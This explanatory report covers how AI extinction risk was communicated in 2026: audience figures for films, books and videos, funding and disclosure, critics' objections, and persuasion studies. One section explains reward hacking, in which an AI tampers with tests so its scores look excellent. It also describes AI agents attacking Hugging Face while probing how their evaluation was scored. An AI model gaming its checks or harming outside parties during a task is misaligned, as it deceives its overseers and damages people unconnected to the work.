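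*The AI Doc* opened in 786 cinemas on 27 March 2026 and took $646,020 that weekend, according to box-office records from The Numbers. At an assumed $12 a ticket, that is about 23 people per cinema per day. Takings fell by 61% the next weekend, and the film finished its two-week run with $1,271,825, or about 106,000 tickets. If everyone stayed for all 104 minutes, they watched about 184,000 hours in total. People watched the *AI 2027* video for more than seven times as many hours. Even if only a third of that viewing was American, it would be more than double the cinema total.

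Poor reviews weren't the reason. Apple TV's *The AI Doc* lists 49 positive reviews out of 57.

The film's arrival on Netflix and several other services looked well timed. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced it on 15 September, the morning after two national networks had led their evening news with AI. The announcement, from an advocacy group whose founders appear in the film, said that "hundreds of millions" of people could now see it conveniently, but the number who watched is certainly far smaller. In the week of 14–20 September, the film wasn't on Netflix's (2026) list of its ten most-watched English-language films worldwide. *Shrek* was tenth with 2.2 million views, so *The AI Doc* had no more than that.

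This doesn't mean the film failed on Netflix. It may have been available for only five or six days that week, and a worldwide list is weak evidence of a film's audience in the United States. One million views would have been about ten times its cinema audience.

The film also gave its makers a reason to appear on other programmes. In October, Roher said on Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) that he was "really scared" and was struggling to put what he had learned out of his mind. Center for Humane Technology's companion page, *The AI Doc*, offers viewers who want to act a discussion guide and a campaign to join. There seems to be no public count of how many people have used the guide or joined the campaign.

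### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it soon ranked seventh on *The New York Times*' combined print and e-book nonfiction list. The list doesn't include sales figures, and no reliable total seems to be public. *Regime Change*, a book about Trump, gives a sense of how many copies a nonfiction bestseller can sell. Barrow (2026), in *New Trump book, 'Regime Change,' has sold 300,000 copies*, reports that it had the best opening week of any hardcover nonfiction book in 2026, with the 300,000 copies including preorders, e-books and audiobooks. A book about AI that sold as well would still have had only one buyer for every 30 views of the *AI 2027* video, although a reader may spend six hours with the book, compared with nine minutes for a typical viewer of the video.

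Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry recommended the book, but reviews in *The New York Times* and *The Atlantic* were hostile.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may have had more influence on people who never opened it than on its readers. Its publication gave interviewers such as Hank Green and Ezra Klein a reason to invite its authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The title also states the thesis in six words that anyone can repeat or dispute, but it omits the book's condition that the builders use anything like current methods and understanding. Someone who knows only the title could think Yudkowsky and Soares consider safe superintelligence impossible, when they argue that nobody yet knows how to build it.

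### Comedians and video essayists

In September 2026, the stand-up comedian Josh Johnson and the video-essay channel Barry's Economics both covered AI risk for audiences who usually come for jokes or economics. YouTube publishes view counts for such videos, but only their creators can see how long people watched and how many viewers were American.

Comedy can draw large audiences. A 56-minute special by the stand-up comedian Jo Koy had about 2.5 million views worldwide in its first week on Netflix, the same week that *The AI Doc* did not make the film list.

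A comedy monologue suits contradictions. The people building AI say it might kill everyone, yet they keep building it. An audience can grasp that in one sentence, without knowing anything about computing. Explaining why they keep building takes longer. Suppose two companies would both be safer if both slowed down, but each would lose its business if it slowed down alone. Each has a reason to continue whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both slow down. A comedian who stops at the contradiction may leave the audience thinking that the executives are lying or mad.

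A video essay is long enough to explain the second step, and an economics channel's viewers may already know similar problems from overfishing or price wars. In the interview with Democracy Now!, Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, compared AI development to an arms race and argued that the race will change once the participants fear a loss for everyone more than losing to each other.

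### What each format can explain

The figures below come from different kinds of measurement and include several successes, so they don't show what a typical piece achieves. The comedy special is there only for scale.

| Format | Example | Audience | Best suited to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrated scenario | AI in Context's *AI 2027* video | 8.9 million views worldwide by December 2025 | A chain of events |
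| Short clip | Michael Trazzi's most popular TikTok clip | 1.4 million views worldwide by 2025 | A single claim |
| Long interview | All episodes of the Future of Life Institute's podcast | About 1 million YouTube views worldwide by 2025 | Objections and replies |
| Animated explainer | Siliconversations' video about emailing politicians | 80,000 views by 2025 | A mechanism nobody can film |
| Comedy monologue | Jo Koy's special | 2.5 million views worldwide, 14–20 September 2026 | A contradiction |
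| Cinema documentary | *The AI Doc* | About 106,000 US tickets, March–April 2026 | Why people disagree |
| Popular book | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Seventh on a national bestseller list, October 2025 | A complete argument |

The long interview is the only spoken format here that lets an interviewer raise an objection, hear the reply and press further. But most viewers leave early, so a guest's answer to the best objection may reach only a small part of the audience. An editor can turn that answer into a clip that many more people see, but the clip may leave out the objection.

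Animation can show what no camera can record, such as a system changing during training. But speculation is as easy to animate as established fact, and it looks just as definite on screen. A careful narrator can say which is which, but viewers who aren't listening at that moment will miss it.

Documentary podcasts must also simplify people's positions. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Andy Mills Discusses*, the maker of the podcast *The Last Invention* explains that his team reduced the technology world's arguments about AI to the three camps he considered most influential. One camp thinks the race to build AI could end in extinction. Three camps are easy to follow, but influence in the technology industry is a poor guide to which arguments are best. The scheme also makes it harder to place someone who fears for her job but thinks talk of extinction is nonsense.

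Even advocates choose among formats mostly by judgement. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) suggests three videos to send to friends: an episode of Ezra Klein's show, a Kurzgesagt animation, and an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast about the Hugging Face attack. He tells readers they know best what will appeal to the people around them. He left out the *AI 2027* video, although his own organisation made it, perhaps because the scenario dated from early 2025 and was out of date.

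### Is there a formula?

Widely seen pieces about AI risk often tell a story about people, explain concretely how current systems could lead to harm, use few technical terms and have a familiar host. Unsuccessful pieces may share these features, so looking only at successes can make the features seem more important than they are.

Human characters may help to hold an audience, but they are neither necessary nor enough to attract a large one. *The AI Doc* has a stronger human story than most, with a director about to become a father, but its cinema audience was small. *Writing Doom*, a drama, had a small fraction of the *AI 2027* video's views. Kurzgesagt has built its huge following with animations that usually have a narrator and no human characters.

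Content doesn't need to describe a concrete path to harm to reach a wide audience. The 2023 statement on extinction made news around the world, though it was one sentence long and didn't explain how AI might kill anyone. The Grok video was about something that had already happened, yet it had less than a third as many views as a speculative scenario.

It is harder to tell whether avoiding technical language helps content reach people, because nearly everything made for the public avoids it, including most of what fails to find an audience. Exceptions include Robert Miles's popular appearances on Computerphile, a channel about computing. Its viewers chose a technical subject, so his success there is weak evidence that a general audience would tolerate the same vocabulary.

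The case that a familiar host increases reach is the weakest of the four. AI in Context was a new channel when it released its most successful video, and few people had heard of Jacob Coxon before his resignation post. A host's familiarity may still affect whether viewers believe what they hear.

Timing and luck probably explain more than any of these features. The best test is the resignation posts that Lichtenberg compared, which carried nearly the same message in the same format but drew vastly different audiences. He notes that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, there was no public backlash against data centers for his warning to draw on. But good timing alone isn't enough, since *The AI Doc* didn't reach the Netflix list during September's coverage.

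AI in Context's makers also underestimated the audience for their first video, which was about 180 times their highest guess. Since the people who wrote, filmed and edited the video were that far off, a list of features drawn up afterwards is unlikely to predict an audience much better.

### One idea in two formats

A central idea in AI safety is that a system may pursue a measurable substitute for what its developers want. Suppose a company wants correct software, so it trains an AI by rewarding it whenever a program it writes passes a set of tests. The AI gets the same reward for tampering with the tests as for writing a correct program. Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, so if tampering is easier to find than a correct solution, the AI may learn to tamper without anyone intending it, and its scores will still look excellent.

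Netflix's short documentary *AI Gone Wild* presents AI risk through a real event, the July attack on Hugging Face. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026) describes how the film reconstructs the break-in, in which OpenAI's agents took about 17,000 actions over two days. The film also includes interviews with the head of Hugging Face and a researcher who investigated the attack. Viewers can see that agents working on an assigned task harmed a company unconnected to that task, without having to imagine a future machine.

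The dramatisation loses some accuracy. Netflix's article says the agents "conspired to cheat", but investigators at METR found that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to get the answers. The producers also used AI to generate a different voice for each of several agents. The showrunner, Steve Yaccino, said the agents had disagreed with one another and used emotional words and exclamation marks. The voices therefore have a basis in the record, but an excited voice can easily lead viewers to assume that the agent felt excitement, which its words don't establish. A reconstruction of what agents did also can't by itself explain how training made them likely to do it. A viewer could conclude that these particular agents were villains, and miss the possibility that the same kind of scoring would produce similar behaviour in others.

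*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses an analogy to explain why an AI's wants might differ from its developers' goal. Evolution favoured human ancestors who ate energy-rich food, partly by giving them a taste for sweetness. That worked while sweet things contained energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste and provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI similarly produces a system whose wants matched the developers' goal under past conditions, but may depart from it in bizarre ways once the system has more options.

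Readers can follow this analogy without knowing any computing, and it explains why good behaviour during training is limited reassurance. But it can't show how often the problem occurs in real systems or how far their behaviour will depart from what developers saw in training. It also omits that developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately stop a training run, test the system and change what they reward. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such corrections are likely to fail against a system smarter than the people making them, and that the first failure could leave no chance to try again. They spend much of the book on that reply, and an interviewer who has time only for the sweetener example will leave it out.

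## Who pays for and organises communication about AI risk, and what do critics say?

Philanthropists and nonprofit groups pay for many of the videos that warn about AI. AI companies and their investors pay for product advertising and have put much larger sums into politics. Audiences often can't tell who paid, because US disclosure rules cover the promotion of products and candidates better than the promotion of ideas.

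### Money behind the warnings

The biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) describes Coefficient Giving as the largest source of money for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. Its recipients include 80,000 Hours, which makes AI in Context, and the animation studios Rational Animations and Kurzgesagt.

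The Future of Life Institute's wealth comes mostly from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. The institute funds creators who make videos about AI risk. The campaign group ControlAI has worked with YouTube channels on videos that ask viewers to write to their political representatives.

Spending on videos is modest by advertising standards. Rational Animations' $4.4 million was more than half the total for all the channels in Marcus Abramovitch's study, so together they had spent less than $8.8 million by September 2025, even counting the value of creators' unpaid work.

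Some funders now want to train new communicators as well as support existing ones. Mox, the San Francisco venue where Abramovitch met many of the people he surveyed, has advertised a paid, full-time, three-month fellowship for 20 creators, who would make long YouTube videos, podcasts or short clips. Mox calls this "attention arbitrage" because it estimates that each dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 viewer-minutes. At that rate, $1 million would buy less than half a minute of viewing per American adult, even if all the viewers were in the United States.

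A fellowship's organisers can influence what audiences hear without dictating content, because they choose who gets three paid months to practise. The examples Mox wants fellows to follow are the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, Robert Miles, AI in Context and the *AI 2027* scenario. Someone who dismisses extinction warnings would probably not apply, and might not be accepted.

### Money behind the industry's message

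AI companies mostly advertise their products as useful. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, reports in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the more than seventy AI commercials he looked at stressed entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Some showed AI organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter or helping with a eulogy. Companies also pay individual creators. CNBC reported in early 2026 that Google and Microsoft had paid some of them $400,000 to $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months. One such contract could pay for two or three videos like AI in Context's, including staff time.

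The industry's political spending is larger still. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It opposes state AI laws that it considers burdensome and supports a single national framework. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign to promote the same position.

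Leading the Future's $125 million is at least 14 times what all the channels in Abramovitch's study had spent. But the super PAC's aim is to elect candidates, not to explain a subject as the video channels do, so it is fairer to compare its money with political money on the other side. The contest isn't simply between charities and the industry, because a major donor on that side is the AI company Anthropic, which in February 2026 gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

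### Sponsored segments and disclosure

In a typical sponsored segment, a creator sells about a minute of an episode for a fixed fee or a price per thousand views. The sponsor supplies talking points, which the creator puts into their own words, and usually checks the result before it goes out. The sponsor also provides a link so it can count how many people signed up, bought something or wrote to a politician. A sponsor can also pay for an entire video, which gives it more influence because the payment may then affect the subject and the choice of guests. Both arrangements use the audience's trust in a familiar host.

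The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, expects anyone who endorses a product to disclose any connection to the advertiser that could change how much the audience believes them. Money, free products and family ties all count. The disclosure has to be hard to miss, so a spoken endorsement needs a spoken disclosure, and a line that viewers see only after expanding a video's description isn't enough. The FTC can hold both the advertiser and the creator responsible.

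These rules clearly apply when an AI company pays a podcaster to praise its chatbot, but they may not apply when a charity pays the same podcaster to warn about extinction, because the charity isn't selling anything and the FTC has little authority over charities. The same gap could let an industry-funded nonprofit pay for a video about beating China in AI without disclosing the payment.

Other rules fill part of the gap. Federal law requires radio and television stations to announce who paid for any material they broadcast, including material that promotes an idea, but it doesn't apply this rule to podcasts or YouTube videos. YouTube requires creators to mark videos that contain a sponsor's message. Election law requires super PACs to put their names on their advertisements and to publish their donors and spending, but it doesn't clearly require creators to disclose that a super PAC paid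 them to post on their own accounts. Political nonprofits such as Build American AI generally don't have to name their donors publicly.

A grant to a channel is harder for viewers to notice than a sponsored segment, because the grant isn't tied to a particular part of a video. Foundations and creators often publish their grants, and 80,000 Hours disclosed what its videos cost. But someone who sees a clip on TikTok is unlikely to look up who funds the organisation that made it.

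### Did a public relations firm book Coxon's interviews?

On 24 September 2026, Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, wrote on X that the public relations firm DEY. had booked Jacob Coxon's interviews after he resigned from Anthropic. The firm represents many prominent people in AI safety, according to the post, which a forum user copied to Free Republic (SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*). Pirate Wires considered this newsworthy because Coxon had "insisted that he wasn't working with any third party organizations" and his warning was influencing the national debate about regulation.

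The post makes two allegations. The first, which Pirate Wires attributed to unnamed "familiar sources", is that DEY. booked the interviews. The second, which rests on one unnamed source described as having direct knowledge, is that the firm had also booked the AI safety researcher Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. The second allegation is more serious because it implies that DEY. knew about the resignation beforehand. It would have been quite ordinary for a firm to start handling Coxon's media requests after his post spread.

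No contract or correspondence seems to be public, so neither allegation is established. Coxon did plan his publicity to some extent, since he gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before posting, but that doesn't show who helped him. Pirate Wires paraphrased his denial instead of quoting it, so it is unclear whether he denied having any help at all or only help with the resignation. His line "This is not a marketing stunt", from the resignation thread, was about whether AI developers sincerely fear extinction, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

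If both allegations are true, Coxon gave a misleading account of how his message spread, and audiences have reason to be warier of what he says about himself. The allegations would not weaken his claim that AI developers hold this fear, because colleagues backed it under their own names. Pirate Wires also has connections through its founder, Mike Solana, who has worked as a marketing executive at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI.

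### Are the warnings advertising?

Serazio argues that warnings of extinction, "intentional or not", support AI companies' pitch to investors. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and in his view AI is so expensive that investors have to believe it will be extraordinarily powerful. A warning that AI could kill everyone implies that it will be that powerful.

He writes that the risks can be real and the warnings can still help to sell shares. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) goes further and calls such warnings a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" based on "literally nothing". She adds that many readers wrote to her because they couldn't see what an industry would gain by saying it was working towards human extinction.

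Her readers had a point, because a warning that makes a product sound powerful also makes it sound like something a government should restrict, as Bernie Sanders already wanted to do. Whether such warnings raise a company's value overall depends on whether investors think more about the product's power or the risk of restriction, and neither writer offers evidence on that.

The companies' behaviour only partly fits the criticism that danger sells AI. Serazio found that their commercials emphasised empowerment and efficiency, not danger. He could answer that companies aim commercials at customers and warnings at investors. But Anthropic didn't appear to have managed the September warnings for investors. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an analysis for communications professionals, argued that the company had lost control of its safety story within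 48 hours, and that the colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon were a bigger problem for it than Coxon himself.

The response of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fits the criticism better. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building. An executive who endorses a warning and continues as before gets credit for candour while giving up little. But Amodei might also sincerely believe that a rival would build the technology less carefully if Anthropic stopped. He would have said the same thing in either case, so readers can't tell from his statement which explanation is right.

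A speaker's incentives affect how much his words reveal about what he believes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker believes his own warning. If a chief executive would give the warning 90% of the time when he believed it and 60% when he didn't, hearing it should raise the listener's estimate only to 60% (0.9 divided by 1.5). If an employee who loses money by speaking out would do so 30% of the time when he believed the warning and 3% when he didn't, the estimate should rise to 91% (0.3 divided by 0.33). This is why Coxon's unvested shares matter more than Amodei's agreement.

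Neither percentage is the chance that AI will kill anyone. Speakers can be sincere and still be wrong, and a company can profit from a true warning. To judge the claim itself, listeners need evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's honesty, such as outside investigators' records of what AI agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry imposed the extinction story on the public by cultivating a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, so interviewers assume that the people who make AI must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that an estimate above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball is right that the presenter missed an opportunity to ask where the number came from. But his own history is evidence against his claim that the industry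 imposed the story. He traces the warnings to Stephen Hawking, a physicist, and to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

### Do they invite rules that favour large companies?

Critics with very different politics suspect that large AI companies want the public to be frightened because the companies want to be regulated. Tenbarge says warnings about AI influence "the trajectory of government regulations", and Bonilla and Bode made similar charges in September. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets the rules or regulators that suit it.

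Fear of AI creates demand for rules such as licences, safety tests and audits. Much of the cost of complying is the same for a company of any size. If that cost is $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half. Large companies also have the staff to advise legislators on the details of the rules. Supporting regulation in public could therefore leave them with fewer competitors.

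The point about costs is sound, but legislators can avoid much of the problem by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on advanced AI covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It doesn't affect start-ups that build apps on another company's model.

The industry's political money also goes to both sides of the debate over regulation. If big AI companies as a group expected to gain from strict rules, OpenAI's president would have little reason to help fund a committee that opposes them. Anthropic's $20 million fits the criticism better, since it went to a group that wants safeguards. But regulatory capture can also produce weak rules. Many companies would benefit from a lenient national law that overrode stricter state laws, and the campaign for one stresses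 economic growth and competition with China, a case that doesn't depend on the risk of extinction.

A slowdown is harder to assess. In the short run it would hold back the leading companies most, because they have the most advanced models to delay. But it could protect them for years if it also stopped newer companies from catching up, which would depend on what the rules prohibited and who enforced them. This possible advantage to the leaders is a good reason to keep companies from writing the rules, but it isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary. Pollution is harmful even if oil companies prefer pollution rules that small refiners can't afford.

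### Do they come from one small movement?

Goertzel argues that Coxon was not an ordinary programmer who became alarmed by his work. In 2021, before he worked on advanced language models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics with technology. The college had reportedly received effective altruist money. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, reports that he received $20,159 the following year from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel says the programme certainly existed but calls the exact figure "online gossip". 80,000 Hours had for years advised people who wanted to have a big impact to take jobs at leading AI companies and change them from within.

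He infers that Coxon had already reached his conclusion when he joined the industry, and that an organised network helped him time his exit for maximum effect. On this view, the movement trains the people who give the warnings, funds the organisations that repeat them and holds assumptions that outsiders don't share. A member of the public who hears from a researcher, a charity and a YouTube channel may think three independent sources agree, when they are closer to a single source.

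That is a good reason to count such sources carefully, but Goertzel has better evidence of Coxon's background than of coordination. He says the timing "probably" wasn't a coincidence. A scholarship from 2022 isn't payment for a post in 2026, and Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. People who already worried about AI had an obvious reason to study it and to join others who worried, so their membership in the movement doesn't show that they got the belief from it.

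The concern also extends well beyond the effective altruism movement. Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch After Dire Warnings* took up Coxon's charge that companies are racing ahead without adequate safeguards. Ralph Nader founded Public Citizen, a consumer group, in 1971, long before effective altruism existed. The group has its own agenda of restraining corporations, but it doesn't depend on the movement's philosophy. Hinton formed his view after decades of work on neural networks, and senators as far apart politically as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders took the warning seriously. They may all have heard the arguments from the same few writers, so they are better examples of people persuaded by the arguments than of people who reached them independently.

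Goertzel also criticises the movement's reasoning. He attributes to it the longtermist view that the trillions of people who might live in the future matter far more than the eight billion alive now, and that preventing a catastrophe is therefore the most important task. He then describes two of Bostrom's ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system need not have good goals. Instrumental convergence is that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and remove obstacles.

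Someone can reject longtermism and still accept the warning, because the death of everyone now alive would be a catastrophe even if future people didn't matter. The argument depends more on Bostrom's two ideas, which critics can dispute directly, for instance by arguing that a system trained on human writing will absorb human values along with its abilities. That objection is about AI, so its merit doesn't depend on Coxon's contact with effective altruists.

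### Interests among sceptics and optimists

Goertzel has a stake in the dispute too. He founded SingularityNET, which has its own cryptocurrency and aims to build human-level AI outside the big companies. A long pause would stop his work as well as theirs. His account of Coxon's career could still be accurate.

Ed Zitron, who argues that the AI industry is a bubble, is also a publicist whose clients are mostly technology companies, including some in AI, as Longreads notes in recommending a profile of him. A publicist with AI clients would normally gain by praising AI, so this apparent conflict of interest should favour the opposite conclusion. His audience may influence him more. Longreads says he offers readers the "seductive promise" of a comeuppance for the industry, and a writer with that following would have something to lose by deciding that AI works well. Tenbarge also sells newsletter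 subscriptions, so she has some reason to tell her readers what they like to hear, as does any YouTuber whose subscribers came for warnings of doom.

The industry's optimists have the most money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and executives who hold shares get richer when investors believe their forecasts. Serazio's argument applies to these people more directly than to Coxon. A promise that AI will cure diseases also makes the technology sound powerful, and gives customers and legislators no reason to be cautious.

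## Do coverage, podcasts and videos change what people believe?

Warnings about AI can make people think a catastrophe is more likely, at least for a few minutes after they read or hear them. There is much less evidence that the change lasts. Coverage of extinction peaked in September 2026, and the best before-and-after comparison for that month shows that opinion barely changed, although the survey question was about everyday harm rather than extinction.

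Experiments are the best way to test whether a message changes what people believe, because researchers randomly assign who sees it. The groups then differ, on average, only in what they saw. But in a review of 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) found that only 12.4%, about 31, used survey experiments, while nearly 60% were ordinary surveys. The empirical studies hardly ever dealt with artificial general intelligence, the human-level or better AI that most extinction warnings are about.

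### What alarming headlines do to readers

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, ran the largest of these experiments on extinction warnings. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three studies with 10,800 participants in total (3,000, 3,000 and 4,800), recruited in 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were in the United States except for 1,500 Britons in the second study.

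The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines: one group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in content but not tone.

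The headlines about a threat to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. An increase of 0.25 points is what would happen if one reader in four moved up a step and nobody else changed. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the increase was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale. It was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, three or four would still be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance.

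The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, so someone who thinks AI could end humanity but won't may have struggled to answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first study and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The effect they found repeatedly was on the capability question. So headlines seem to persuade people mainly that AI *could* cause a catastrophe, which is also the claim people agree with most in national polls.

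Participants answered right after reading, and the study reports no follow-up, so the effect could have disappeared by the next morning. Some of the effect may also not be persuasion, because people who have just read five headlines about doom have doom in mind, and some will guess what the researchers are looking for. On the other hand, five headlines are far less exposure than a two-hour interview, and they came without a presenter whom the reader already trusted.

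### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often complain that extinction warnings distract from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates extreme risks, disputes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about bias, misinformation and job loss.

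Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
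| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | No, but very close |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Six of the seven changes are increases. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about other harms, perhaps because any bad news about AI makes the rest seem more believable. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, narrowly missed significance. The third study was larger and did not replicate the fall, and its result makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The simple average of the two studies is a fall of 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which leaves room for a small distraction effect but not a large one.

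People also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophic ones, and more likely to do so, even when they had just read the extinction headlines. Yet they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. It is more plausible that many people use the top of such a scale for anything very bad than that they think human extinction would matter about as much as biased software. This is another reason to doubt that they hold precise views about extinction.

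These results concern what individual readers think, but critics also worry about institutions. A legislature has limited hearing days, and a foundation that funds research on extinction can't spend the same dollar on algorithmic bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. The review concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

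*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one form of the institutional version of the complaint into steps: talk of extinction creates hype, hype attracts investment, and investment draws attention from present harms. Each step could be wrong. ChatGPT's success could have caused both the fear and the investment, without the fear causing the investment. More investment also might not reduce attention to current harms, because companies worry about harms that damage their brands. The paper does accept that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from those harms.

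Distraction is easy to imagine in television news, because a half-hour programme that leads with extinction has less time for everything else. But the networks' September reports also covered the attack on Hugging Face, a harm that had already happened and that viewers may not have heard about in July. To settle the institutional question, researchers would have to count things such as hearings, grants and minutes of airtime before and after a wave of extinction coverage.

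### From belief to support for policy

Making people more worried doesn't necessarily change what they want the government to do. In YouGov's 2023 wording test, reading the open letter's warning first made no clear difference to support for a six-month pause, though the test was too small to detect a modest effect.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked people about policies and gave them a petition for responsible AI development to support or sign, but their article focuses on beliefs about risk.

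*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of attitudes to European Union rules, found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of the rules. That interest was not directly linked to support for regulation, which depended more on whether people thought existing rules went far enough. The data are correlational and European, so they are only weak evidence about Americans. They suggest that a video explaining how AI might escape control would build less support for regulation than one arguing that current law wouldn't stop it.

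General questions also leave little room for persuasion. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 91% of Americans said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Communicators have more room to change how strongly people feel, which specific rules they want, and whether AI comes close to the cost of living as a voting issue.

### An hour with a persuasive speaker

Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments that Kestin had collected beforehand. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

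*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports results for 89 attendees who answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. On average, they put the probability that AI would cause extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity, at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it. The question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded".

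Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. The average rose by about six points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median can jump a whole range when only a few people near the middle change their answers.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
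| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all about the subject.)

The pattern makes sense, because an argument is less likely to change the mind of someone who has already heard it. The four groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. The apparent reversal among experts comes from only two people and means very little. The other groups' results are also harder to interpret, because the survey waited until after the event to ask how much people had already heard. Someone who had just found the talk eye-opening may have underestimated how much they knew before.

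Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares interpret this as people updating their beliefs, but it could equally mean that an hour with one articulate guest makes a difficult question seem easier than it is.

The survey had no control group of similar people who heard a different talk, or none. Without one, researchers can't separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure of sitting in a room where the speaker evidently hoped for a particular answer. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. About 180 people attended, and half are missing from the comparison, including 40 who answered only the first survey. If some of those 40 left because the talk annoyed them, the average increase is too high. Kestin and Soares were also the moderator and the speaker, although they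 describe most of these limits themselves.

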